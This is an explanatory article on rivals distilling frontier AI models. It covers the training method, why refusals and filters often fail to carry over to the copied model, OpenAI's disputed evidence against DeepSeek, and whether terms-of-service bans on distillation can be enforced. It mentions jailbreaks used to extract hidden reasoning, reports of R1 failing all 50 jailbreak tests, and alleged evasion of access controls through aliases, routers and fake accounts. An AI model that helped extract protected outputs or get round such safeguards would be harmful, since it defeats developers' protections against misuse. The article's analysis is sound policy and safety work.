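# Distillation of frontier AI models by rivals and the loss of the developer's safeguards

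## What a rival can copy from a model's answers, and what it cannot

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Most large AI developers distill their own models, often to make a cheap small model out of an expensive large one. The practice became disputed when US developers began accusing Chinese competitors of training on the answers of American models without permission. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accused the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek and two others in February 2026, and three US security agencies later issued a joint advisory, as ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* recounts.

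Much of the dispute over distillation is commercial, but a narrower part concerns safety. The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, pays both to make the model capable and to keep people from using it to build weapons or break into computers. A competitor that trains its own model on the answers may get much of the ability without any of the safeguards. Whether that happens depends on what the answers contain and what the competitor does afterwards.

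A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes the models "open-weight". OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access through chat products or an API, which lets a customer's program send requests and get text back.

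Much distillation is uncontroversial. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how Google trained its Gemma 3 models with help from a larger teacher, and how several laboratories now train separate specialist models for mathematics, code and other areas, then distil them all into a single student. NVIDIA used more than ten such specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Some outsiders distil with the permission of the teacher's owner. OpenAI offers business customers tools for it, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Even the agencies' advisory calls distillation a "legitimate and useful technique".

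Third-party distillation uses the same technique, but the company doing it is not the teacher's developer and usually lacks permission. Its critics call it "adversarial", though they define the term differently. CNAS includes a foreign adversary in its definition. In its February 2026 brief *Adversarial Distillation*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, emphasizes covert access and violations of terms of use.

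### From prompts to a new model

In the simplest form of distillation, the copier chooses prompts, collects the teacher's answers, filters them, and fine-tunes the student, which means it continues training an existing model on the chosen examples. In *The Anatomy of a Chinese Knowledge Distillation Campaign*, Shea-Blymyer and Miller divide the process slightly differently, into "select, seed, steer, generate, and train".

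No accused company has published its recipe in this detail, but academic groups have published theirs. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than a thousand controlled experiments across the stages of such a pipeline, using open-weight models as teachers. They compared 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science to use as prompts. Some questions came from human forums and contests, and other models had written the rest. Using one or two good sources worked better than using a broad mixture. They then kept the harder questions and sampled up to sixteen answers to each from the teacher, which enlarged the dataset without requiring more questions. Filtering the answers for correctness gave no significant gain. The final set held 1.2 million examples. A small student with seven billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), fine-tuned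 on that set, scored 53% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, about 15 points above a student of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from its own R1 model.

Training the student on answers from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, worked better than training it on answers from DeepSeek-R1, even though QwQ-32B scored lower on the target tests. So the strongest model is not necessarily the best one to copy.

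The arithmetic of the last step matters for everything that follows. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of words. Given a prompt *s* and a teacher's answer made of tokens *u*₁ to *u*ⱼ, fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{j} \log p(u_j \mid s, u_{<j})$$

where *p* is the probability that the student assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Lowering *L* makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Training adds up this quantity over every example in the dataset, and over nothing else. A behaviour that the teacher has but that never appears in the collected text contributes no term to the sum.

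### Working from text alone

The original, technical form of distillation uses the teacher model's probabilities as well as its text. At each position, the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the student learns to match them all. It learns, for example, that "Paris" was nearly certain and "Lyon" was a distant second. This requires access to those probabilities and, in the usual versions, a vocabulary that teacher and student share. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this form is impossible through a commercial API, because the API does not expose the necessary information. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, treats this as a practical limit for anyone distilling from GPT-5 or Claude.

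A rival could get around the limit by stealing the weights, but developers guard those heavily. Distillation uses the text that developers sell, and CNAS points out that it bypasses the defences around the weights.

A student trained only on the text of the teacher's good answers gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert borrows a result from robotics to show how these mistakes can compound. If the student errs at a rate ε per step while on the teacher's path, its total expected loss over an answer of *L* steps can grow with ε*L*², because one wrong step leads to situations that the training never covered. When the teacher corrects the student's own attempts, the growth falls to ε*L*. Lambert treats this as more of an analogy than a theorem for language models, but it explains why researchers keep looking for ways to get corrections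 from a closed teacher. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), for instance, has the teacher rewrite the full responses of a small web-browsing agent.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes another method. The researchers collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts and trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell those answers from the student's. They then trained the student to write answers that the discriminator scored highly, which gave it feedback on its own writing without further access to the teacher. On the main chat test, their 14-billion-parameter student rose from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat and 50.6 for the same student after plain fine-tuning on the same answers. The researchers call the student comparable to its teacher, but it started only 1.7 points behind, and a test that puts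 an older, much smaller model that close to GPT-5-Chat does not separate the two very well. On two of the three outside tests, plain fine-tuning made the same student slightly worse.

### Answers, reasoning and grades

The simplest thing a copier can ask the teacher model for is a final answer, such as an essay, a function or the result of a calculation. Early public datasets consisted mostly of final answers. Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset had 52,000 prompts and, by Lambert's count, about 10 million tokens, or roughly 200 tokens per prompt.

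Before they answer, current models write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A student model that trains on these traces can learn the method as well as the result. The OpenThoughts set has roughly 8,000 tokens per prompt, forty times Alpaca's figure. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes the traces as the main target of copying, since reasoning is central to performance and expensive to develop. For the same reason, companies that sell closed reasoning models typically hide the full traces. Some copiers have tried to extract them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do what it would otherwise refuse, or by asking the model to reconstruct its reasoning afterward. Others have turned to open-weight teachers, which show their full traces.

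A rival can also use the teacher model to grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a problem many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the student more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. A short program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large codebase has been converted into another language with every feature intact. CNAS lists grading by American models as one of four methods of adversarial distillation. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a rival can ask the grader to explain its criteria, which gives the rival more reasoning text.

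How much grading helps is disputed. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, posted in August 2026 under the name natolambert, Lambert argued that it would not give a big lift, that graders during reinforcement learning are messy, and that nobody can afford to run the strongest models as graders. The student must still generate the attempts, which takes most of the computing power. Lambert said copying helps in early fine-tuning on reasoning traces, with datasets on the order of a million prompts. This is a practitioner's judgement with no measurements to support it, but CNAS has no measurements against it either.

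The choice of signal matters less for safeguards than one might expect, because an answer, a trace or a grade covers only what the copier asked about. For example, a grade from a rubric for tidy code measures only how tidy the code is.

### Three layers of safeguards

The word "safeguards" covers quite different things, and they sit in different places.

Developers train a model to decline harmful requests, and the model's weights store what it learns. Refusals are text, so a rival can in principle collect them like any other answers, but only by sending requests that the model will refuse. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes the usual way to pass safety to a student model on purpose: gather harmful prompts, sample the teacher's replies, run them through a separate safety classifier, and fine-tune the student on the replies that the classifier accepts. A rival that wants coding skill has no reason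 to do this. The method also doesn't always work. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that some students became less safe after training on a teacher's refusals.

A rival cannot copy deployment safeguards by training on a model's answers, because these safeguards are programs and office procedures separate from the model. They include classifiers that block dangerous requests and replies, identity checks on new accounts, monitoring for patterns of misuse, and bans. If a filter blocks a request and the API returns a stock apology, a rival could train on that apology. The rival's model would then occasionally apologise, which is a small amount of refusal training, but the filter itself would remain on the first developer's servers. The filter does limit what the rival can copy, because the answers it blocks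 never reach the rival's dataset.

A developer's release and access decisions apply only to its own model. The developer decides who may use the model, in which countries and with which functions, and whether to publish the weights. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company that holds the student model's weights makes its own decisions and may publish those weights. After that, nobody can ban a user or turn on a filter for everyone, and anyone who downloads the weights can train away the remaining refusals.

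### A hundred thousand coding exchanges

Suppose a company wants a better coding model. It sends 100,000 programming requests to a rival's closed model and stores the replies. Of these replies, 99,960 contain working code. The other 40 are refusals, because the requests seemed to be for malware, such as a program that secretly records keystrokes. A refusal contains no code, so it fails the company's automatic tests and the filtering step deletes it, even if nobody at the company intended to remove a safeguard. The company then fine-tunes its own model on the remaining 99,960 exchanges.

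If a user asks the student for help growing a dangerous pathogen, its response depends largely on the model the company started with. The fine-tuning used only coding answers, and nothing in it rewarded declining this request or any other. If the original model had no refusal training, the student still has none. If the original model already declined such requests, the student may still do so, but all 99,960 training examples show a request followed by compliance. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken a student's existing refusals.

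Keeping the 40 refusals would have helped only a little, because they make up 0.04% of the data and all concern malware. To copy how the teacher handles questions about pathogens, the company would have to send it such questions, which would teach the student no programming and might well get the accounts banned.

The student has not learned any biology from these exchanges either, and what it can tell a user about pathogens came from its earlier training. It did become better at programming, so the requests to worry about are the ones the filter threw out. The student may now write a better keystroke recorder than before, and it has no example of refusing to write one. The Frontier Model Forum's brief makes the same argument about cybersecurity and predicts that copied models will keep strong coding abilities but will have learned "little, if any" of the source's safety training.

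### Three claims that can come apart

The concern about copying is that capability transfers to the second developer's model, safeguards do not, and the second developer does not add its own. Any one of these three claims could be false while the other two are true.

The OpenThoughts student shows that some capability does transfer, but people disagree about how much of a rival's progress this explains. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April 2026 that copying lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher's essay, accepts that a frontier model's outputs are a good way to start reasoning training but argues that their effect beyond that has been oversold.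 Lambert goes further and expects the benefit to shrink as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training. A clean test would train the same model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS, which believes the effect is large, concedes that outsiders lack what they would need to run that test and that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

A rival that trains on a model's answers does not copy the developer's filters, bans or release decisions, because these are not part of the model. Whether it copies the model's refusals has to be tested by experiment. Anthropic predicts that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" protections. This is plausible if the rival asks only about code, but less plausible if it collects answers on every subject and keeps them all, including refusals.

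The claim about the second developer concerns a company's conduct, so analyzing the technique cannot settle it. A company that distills a model can still do its own refusal training and put filters on its own service. If it does both well, the lack of refusals in the copied data matters little, at least for people who use the model through that service. If it also publishes the weights, its filters won't apply when people run the model elsewhere.

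## OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by the people behind the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, four months earlier and hid its full reasoning from users. R1 scored about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and coding, showed its reasoning, and had weights that anyone could download. Within days, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had achieved these results partly by copying.

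OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek is the oldest public accusation of distillation against a Chinese developer, and DeepSeek has published an unusually full account of how it trained the model. The case is therefore useful for examining what evidence could show that one company's model learned from another's.

### How DeepSeek says it trained R1

DeepSeek published a paper on R1 when it released the model. A longer, peer-reviewed version by Daya Guo and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025.

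The researchers started from V3-Base, a model that DeepSeek had already trained to predict text. In their first experiment, which produced a model called R1-Zero, they gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, sixteen in the published runs. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format. Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

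$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*. Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are correct and a correct answer earns one point. The mean is then 0.25, each correct attempt gets a value of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write the attempts with positive values and less likely to write the others. During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

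That loop doesn't require text from another company's model, because the model being trained writes every attempt and a short program grades it. So if DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero is accurate, most of the gain in reasoning came from practice, though V3-Base, the model it started from, may already have learned something from other companies' models.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added more training stages to get a usable product. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long, readable examples of reasoning, which it called cold-start data, and ran reinforcement learning on the result. It then had that model write many answers to each problem and kept the good ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning samples. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, some of them from V3's fine-tuning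 data. After fine-tuning on all 800,000 samples, DeepSeek ran a last round of reinforcement learning, in which other models scored the answers for helpfulness and safety.

An outside model could have helped especially with the cold-start data. The set is small and shapes how the model reasons from then on, so a few thousand good traces from o1 would have saved DeepSeek the work of cleaning up R1-Zero's. According to DeepSeek, R1-Zero wrote the drafts, the team kept those with correct answers, and people and V3 then made them readable.

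Text from o1 could also have entered R1's training data through the 800,000 samples, a much larger set. CNAS cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, that R1's fine-tuning data held 6.4 billion tokens, or 8,000 per sample. Extracting that much hidden reasoning from o1 would have been a big operation, whereas a few thousand samples of the same length come to only tens of millions of tokens. A stronger model could also have helped with the larger set by judging which of DeepSeek's own samples to keep, without writing any of the training text.

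### January 2025: a complaint about property

At the end of January 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed suspicious use of OpenAI's API the previous autumn. Its unnamed sources said that people the researchers believed were linked to DeepSeek had been extracting large amounts of data. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek had obtained the data without authorisation (Taipei Times, 2026).

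An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had worked with Microsoft to identify attempts to distil its models and had revoked the accounts responsible. When Fortune asked what evidence it had against DeepSeek, OpenAI declined to give details. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not describe it.

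OpenAI's spokesperson talked about protecting "our IP" and working with the US government to keep "adversaries and competitors" from taking American technology. None of the accusations concerned safeguards. A Gizmodo writer found the complaint hypocritical, coming from a company "infamous for taking content from across the web without permission". That is a fair point about OpenAI's standing to complain, but it has no bearing on what DeepSeek did.

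On 31 January, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had failed to block any of 50 jailbreak prompts, according to a second Fortune (2025) article. Their test could not show why R1 failed. DeepSeek's training process included its own safety stage, so DeepSeek may have done that stage badly, whether or not it had copied anything from OpenAI.

In March 2025, OpenAI discussed DeepSeek in its proposals to the White House for a national AI plan. It wrote mainly about competition with China and the risk that the Chinese government could access users' data or tamper with the models. It also said that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain how to commit identity fraud and steal intellectual property, but it attributed this to the Chinese Communist Party's attitude to American property rights and did not argue that copying had removed a safeguard.

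### The House report of April 2025

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a bipartisan committee that studies competition with the party, published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April 2025. Its four findings concerned distillation, user data flowing to China, political censorship in the chatbot's answers, and DeepSeek's use of restricted Nvidia chips.

In its report on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on the CCP called it "highly likely" that the company had used "unlawful model distillation techniques". The committee wrote that DeepSeek's staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels to hide who they were. American industry leaders had told it of their "high confidence" that this had happened. The committee's press release announcing the report, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese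 AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated without qualification that the report "reveals" unlawfully obtained training material.

The report's most specific evidence is a passage from a letter OpenAI had sent to the committee. The passage contains several kinds of claims, and some deserve more weight than others.

OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got round "guardrails" in its models to extract reasoning outputs. These were presumably the guardrails that hide a model's reasoning, not the ones that make it refuse to help with weapons. The alleged conduct took place on OpenAI's own servers, where OpenAI could see the requests and replies. If the claim is right, DeepSeek's staff had the sort of material that would have been useful as cold-start data. This does not show that DeepSeek trained on it, and OpenAI could not see what happened to the text afterwards. The letter's wording reflects this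 limit, stating that the reasoning outputs "can be used" for distillation.

OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had used its models to grade responses and to "filter and transform training data". This fits the step in the recipe where DeepSeek chose which samples to keep. Grading alone would prove little, because DeepSeek has openly used an OpenAI model as a grader. The R1 paper reports results on two public chat tests that normally use GPT-4 Turbo to compare pairs of answers, and thousands of developers run the same tests. But benchmarking does not explain filtering and transforming training data. OpenAI did not say in the quoted passage how it knew what the data was for, although the prompts might have made that obvious.

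OpenAI also claimed to see "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" in R1 that matched the behaviour of its own models. It told the committee that DeepSeek, rather than an American laboratory, was the first to deploy a model replicating OpenAI's reasoning series. The committee seems to have taken this as a sign of copying, but DeepSeek could also have been first because it worked out the method quickly itself.

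Outsiders cannot check these claims because the committee cites the letter only as a document "on file" and published neither the account records nor the comparison of phrases. The committee also relied on OpenAI, which competes with DeepSeek and stood to gain from restrictions on it. OpenAI's logs may still be accurate, and no other party had them.

The committee contrasted DeepSeek's political censorship with the practice of American companies, which it said "impose safeguards to limit genuinely harmful content". But its pages on distillation described the harm as theft and a breach of OpenAI's terms of use. Its recommendations included federal security standards to protect frontier developers against distillation, but did not address whether copied models refuse dangerous requests.

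### DeepSeek's denial and the problem of the web

DeepSeek gave its most direct answer in its replies to the *Nature* paper's referees, which the journal published along with the referees' comments. The researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They said that V3-Base was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that they had not deliberately added synthetic text from OpenAI. But they acknowledged that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base might have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly.

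That is plausible, and probably true of every large model trained since 2023. People paste ChatGPT's answers into forums, homework sites and datasets, and crawlers collect them with everything else. This accidental collection could also explain most of the evidence that an outsider could find in R1.

In the best-known example, users noticed in December 2024 that V3 often introduced itself as ChatGPT. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, treated this as a measure of how much DeepSeek had distilled when he testified to the House committee a year after its report (Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). Direct distillation could produce this behaviour, but so could training on many web pages in which an assistant says it is ChatGPT. Training leaves no record of where a piece of text came from, because an answer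 that DeepSeek bought through an alias changes the weights in the same way as the same answer copied from a public forum.

Shared phrases have the same weakness. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, mentions developers who claimed that an updated R1 had copied Google's Gemini models in 2025. A similar style may well be a reason to investigate, but it cannot show how the model acquired that style.

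DeepSeek answered part of this worry by saying that it had collected V3-Base's training text up to July 2024, before o1 existed, so the crawl could not have contained o1's reasoning. It also ran its reinforcement learning on a small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family that predates o1, and reported large gains on the mathematics tests there too. This supports the claim that a model can learn long reasoning by practising on checkable problems, without imitating a reasoning model. Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told *Nature*'s news staff that he could not rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested DeepSeek would not have needed them.

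Evidence that the recipe works does not prove that DeepSeek used only that recipe. The Qwen experiment tests the first stage, but the suspicion is mostly about later stages, where a few thousand traces from another model or an outside grader could have saved effort while leaving the published description nearly accurate. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its data but did not release the 800,000 samples, so outsiders cannot check them for OpenAI's text.

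The dates suggest a better test than self-identification. When OpenAI announced o1, it published only a handful of complete examples of the model's reasoning and hid the rest. If R1 reproduced peculiarities of the hidden reasoning that were absent from those examples, a web crawl would be a poor explanation. Only OpenAI holds the traces needed for the comparison. The "reasoning structures" in its letter may refer to something of this kind, but OpenAI has never published the comparison. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether any similarities are specific to o1 or would appear in any model trained to solve mathematics problems.

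### The memo of February 2026

OpenAI wrote to the House committee again on 12 February 2026, in a memo titled *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*. Bloomberg and Reuters quoted from it. By then DeepSeek was preparing a new generation of models, and OpenAI was mainly concerned with what DeepSeek had been doing since R1.

OpenAI's two firmest claims about DeepSeek appear in a Reuters report carried by The News. OpenAI said it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions by reaching its models through third-party routers that disguised where the requests came from. A router here is a service that passes a customer's requests on to many companies' models. OpenAI also wrote that it "knows" that DeepSeek employees wrote code to automatically access American models and collect their outputs for distillation.

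The claim about the accounts is closer to what OpenAI could observe than the claim about the code. OpenAI can directly observe traffic through its own service, but tying an account to a DeepSeek employee requires a further inference. The wording Bloomberg reported was more cautious about this connection, which an internal review "suggests". The claim about the code covers "US AI models" in general, so it reaches beyond OpenAI's own servers, and it includes a purpose, distillation. OpenAI may have had good grounds for it, such as seeing the code or hearing from someone who had, but the quoted sentences do not include them.

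OpenAI devoted more of the memo to the activity around DeepSeek than to DeepSeek itself. It described networks of unauthorised resellers of its services, and it reported activity consistent with distillation by "several major Chinese LLM providers", as Mahmood quotes it, and by some university laboratories. Some of the activity came from Russia. OpenAI wrote of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", and according to Mahmood it had also seen copiers use its models to filter data and to replace human feedback. The 2025 letter had described the same uses, but by fewer companies.

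OpenAI inferred from these observations that DeepSeek was engaged in "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American capabilities. The memo provides some evidence that DeepSeek's staff were still trying to obtain OpenAI's outputs in 2025, but far less evidence of how much those outputs improved any model DeepSeek released.

According to the Taipei Times, OpenAI also wrote in the memo that safeguards often fall away when a company copies capabilities through distillation, which allows wider misuse in areas such as biology and chemistry. It also listed the censorship of subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre among its worries. FDD describes the passage on chemical and biological weapons differently, as an allegation about possible efforts to override ChatGPT's own protections. These are separate problems, because getting ChatGPT to explain a nerve agent would be an attack on OpenAI's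 safeguards, while the loss that Bloomberg describes happens in the copied model.

OpenAI made the safety argument central to its complaint about copying a year after it first complained. The argument soon became standard, and the Frontier Model Forum, of which OpenAI is a founding member, repeated it in a brief later that month. The timing is a reason to be a little wary, since a warning about bioweapons is likely to sway Congress more than a complaint about a competitor's prices, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. However, OpenAI described the loss of safeguards as a general tendency, and its evidence about routers and resellers doesn't show whether DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous requests.

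### What each side has shown

Some facts in the case are undisputed. DeepSeek published R1's weights, described a method that can train a model to reason without copying a stronger one, and acknowledged that V3-Base's training data included text generated by OpenAI's models. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek included that text deliberately.

OpenAI mainly alleges that DeepSeek's employees hid their identities to access its models, extracted reasoning, and used the models to grade and filter training data. It has made this allegation to Congress twice, in specific terms, and has access to records that could support it, but the public has seen none of them. Repetition has made the charge look better supported than it is. Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, said in February 2026 that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". Mahmood told the committee as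 fact that DeepSeek had distilled an American model to create R1, and wrote that independent reporting had corroborated the committee's findings, but he cites the January 2025 articles about OpenAI's investigation and Sacks's remark. He also estimated from DeepSeek's own paper that the company had probably used "a few accounts" to make a few thousand samples, whereas the committee had written of dozens of accounts.

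DeepSeek denies having copied OpenAI's reasoning examples or deliberately trained on its outputs. It has addressed the claim about grading only indirectly, through a published recipe that names V3 as the judge wherever a simple rule could not mark an answer. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about the 2026 memo, and a joint advisory from US agencies that September made further claims about the company. Based on the record, it is most likely that DeepSeek's staff did collect outputs from OpenAI's models and that R1's reasoning still came mostly from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek could settle how much those outputs contributed if it published its training data, and OpenAI could at least narrow the uncertainty by publishing its logs.

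## The bans in the terms of service

The House committee accused DeepSeek both of theft and of breaking OpenAI's terms of use. The second charge is easier to make, because the large American developers forbid customers to use model output to build a rival. The ban is nearly as old as the products. In March 2023 OpenAI already barred customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". It is much less clear whether a court would enforce the ban.

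### What the clauses forbid

The current clauses are similar but don't cover the same conduct. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals keep the 2023 wording almost unchanged, and also forbid extracting output with a program and bypassing the service's protective measures. The agreement for business customers adds two exceptions, which the May 2025 edition defines. A customer may use output to train a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, if it doesn't distribute or sell that model. The customer may also fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service.

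Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbids customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training a competing model. This ban is broader than OpenAI's because it covers competing products of every kind and also forbids helping someone else build one. It may be narrower in one respect, because it restricts customers' reasons for using Claude, while OpenAI's restricts what they do with the output. Suppose a company answers its customers' emails with Claude for a year and then decides to train a chatbot on the saved replies. It could argue that it never accessed Claude for that purpose, but it could not make that argument about replies from ChatGPT.

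Google has narrowed its ban, while xAI has widened its own. In March 2023, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from developing any "machine learning models or related technology", which, read literally, included a spam filter. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* now forbid only models that "compete with the Services", along with attempts to extract or replicate parts of them. The consumer *Terms of Service* of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used to prohibit distilling the service and building models that "compete with xAI". The company now contracts as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. For business customers, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid training any AI system on the output unless the order form permits it. Without that permission, a hospital could not use answers from Grok, the company's model, to train a small tool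 that sorts referral letters, even though the hospital does not compete with the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not define "compete" in their terms. A general chatbot sold to the public plainly competes with ChatGPT. It is less clear whether a model that reads X-rays or a university's free research model does. A customer can also become a competitor without changing anything it does, because the developer has entered its market.

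### Licences that allow it

Developers that publish their weights, by contrast, mostly allow distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and said explicitly that users could distil other models from it. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred customers from using the models' output to improve any other large language model. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta dropped that ban and asked instead that anyone who distributes a model trained on the output put "Llama" at the start of its name. xAI's licence for the open-weight Grok 2 places no restrictions or obligations on the use of outputs, although the company restricts the use of outputs from another of its models.

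One practical reason for the difference is that the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with it, so a ban on training would depend almost entirely on users' honesty.

### Who has agreed to what

A contract binds the people who accept it, but a model's answers also reach many people who haven't. Official resale poses little difficulty. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud must accept Anthropic's terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Users of applications built on a model are harder to bind. SpaceXSI requires its customers to impose equally protective terms on their own users, but states that it has no direct contract with those users. If one of them trains a model on Grok's answers, SpaceXSI's contract claim is against the customer who provided the application.

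Public datasets weaken the ban further. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all give the customer whatever ownership they have of the output. Eric Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that a user may therefore publish ChatGPT's answers under an open licence, and that OpenAI's restrictions do not bind anyone who downloads the data. Hartford builds open models himself, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound as far as contract goes, since the downloader never promised OpenAI anything. It would not protect a company that paid someone to collect the answers and post them, because courts can hold an outsider liable for inducing another person to break a contract.

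OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also limit access to listed countries. None of them lists mainland China, so any use from there breaks the terms. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it doesn't serve, and it gave distillation as one of its reasons. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, for example, may not use Claude for any purpose.

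A breach of these rules is easier to prove than a breach of the ban on competing, because Anthropic only has to establish who the customer is, not what the customer did with the answers. But customers can lie about who they are. According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, used 5,380 fake accounts, most of them tied to Singapore and Japan.

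### Suing for breach of contract

Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford have written the fullest assessment of whether such terms are enforceable. Their paper, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), observes that people break these terms constantly, yet developers had done no more than suspend some accounts. None had sought damages or an injunction. That still seems to be true. OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September 2026 (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026), but no lawsuit by an American developer over distillation has come to light. The lack of known lawsuits does not show that no developer has sought damages, because OpenAI and Anthropic both send such claims to private arbitration, where the public might not hear of them.

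A contract claim is still the developer's most direct legal route, because the customer agreed to the exact rule it broke. The developer would have to prove who was behind the account, what they did with the answers, and that the promise is legally enforceable. Winning would also have to be worth the trouble.

The legal doubt comes mainly from preemption, the doctrine that federal copyright law overrides state-law rights that do the same job as copyright. In 2022, a federal appeals court applied it against Genius, a website that had accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its song lyric transcriptions. The court held that Genius, which didn't own the lyrics, could not use a contract to stop others copying them. A developer that claims control over text nobody owns is in a similar position. Other courts have enforced contracts over uncopyrightable data, on the grounds that a contract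 binds only its parties while copyright binds everyone. A developer's case might depend on which view the court takes.

The problem extends beyond distillation. *Contractual Override* (2025), an article on this conflict, points out that the Copyright Act subjects an owner's exclusive rights to a long list of exceptions. Those exceptions protect very little if any company can remove them with a click-through form. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) uses the term "contractual workaround" for the way AI contracts allocate what a system learns, and offers courts a framework for deciding when to accept it.

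Competition law is another obstacle to enforcing the bans. OpenAI and Anthropic apply California law to most customers, and that law is unusually strict about contracts that stop people from carrying on a lawful business. When both parties are companies, the state's courts weigh a restraint's benefits against its harm to competition, so a ban on training rival models might survive. But Henderson and Lemley expect the clauses against competing to be harder to enforce than those against harmful uses. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, consider going further than leaving the matter to judges, by voiding problematic terms outright and penalising companies that include many unenforceable ones.

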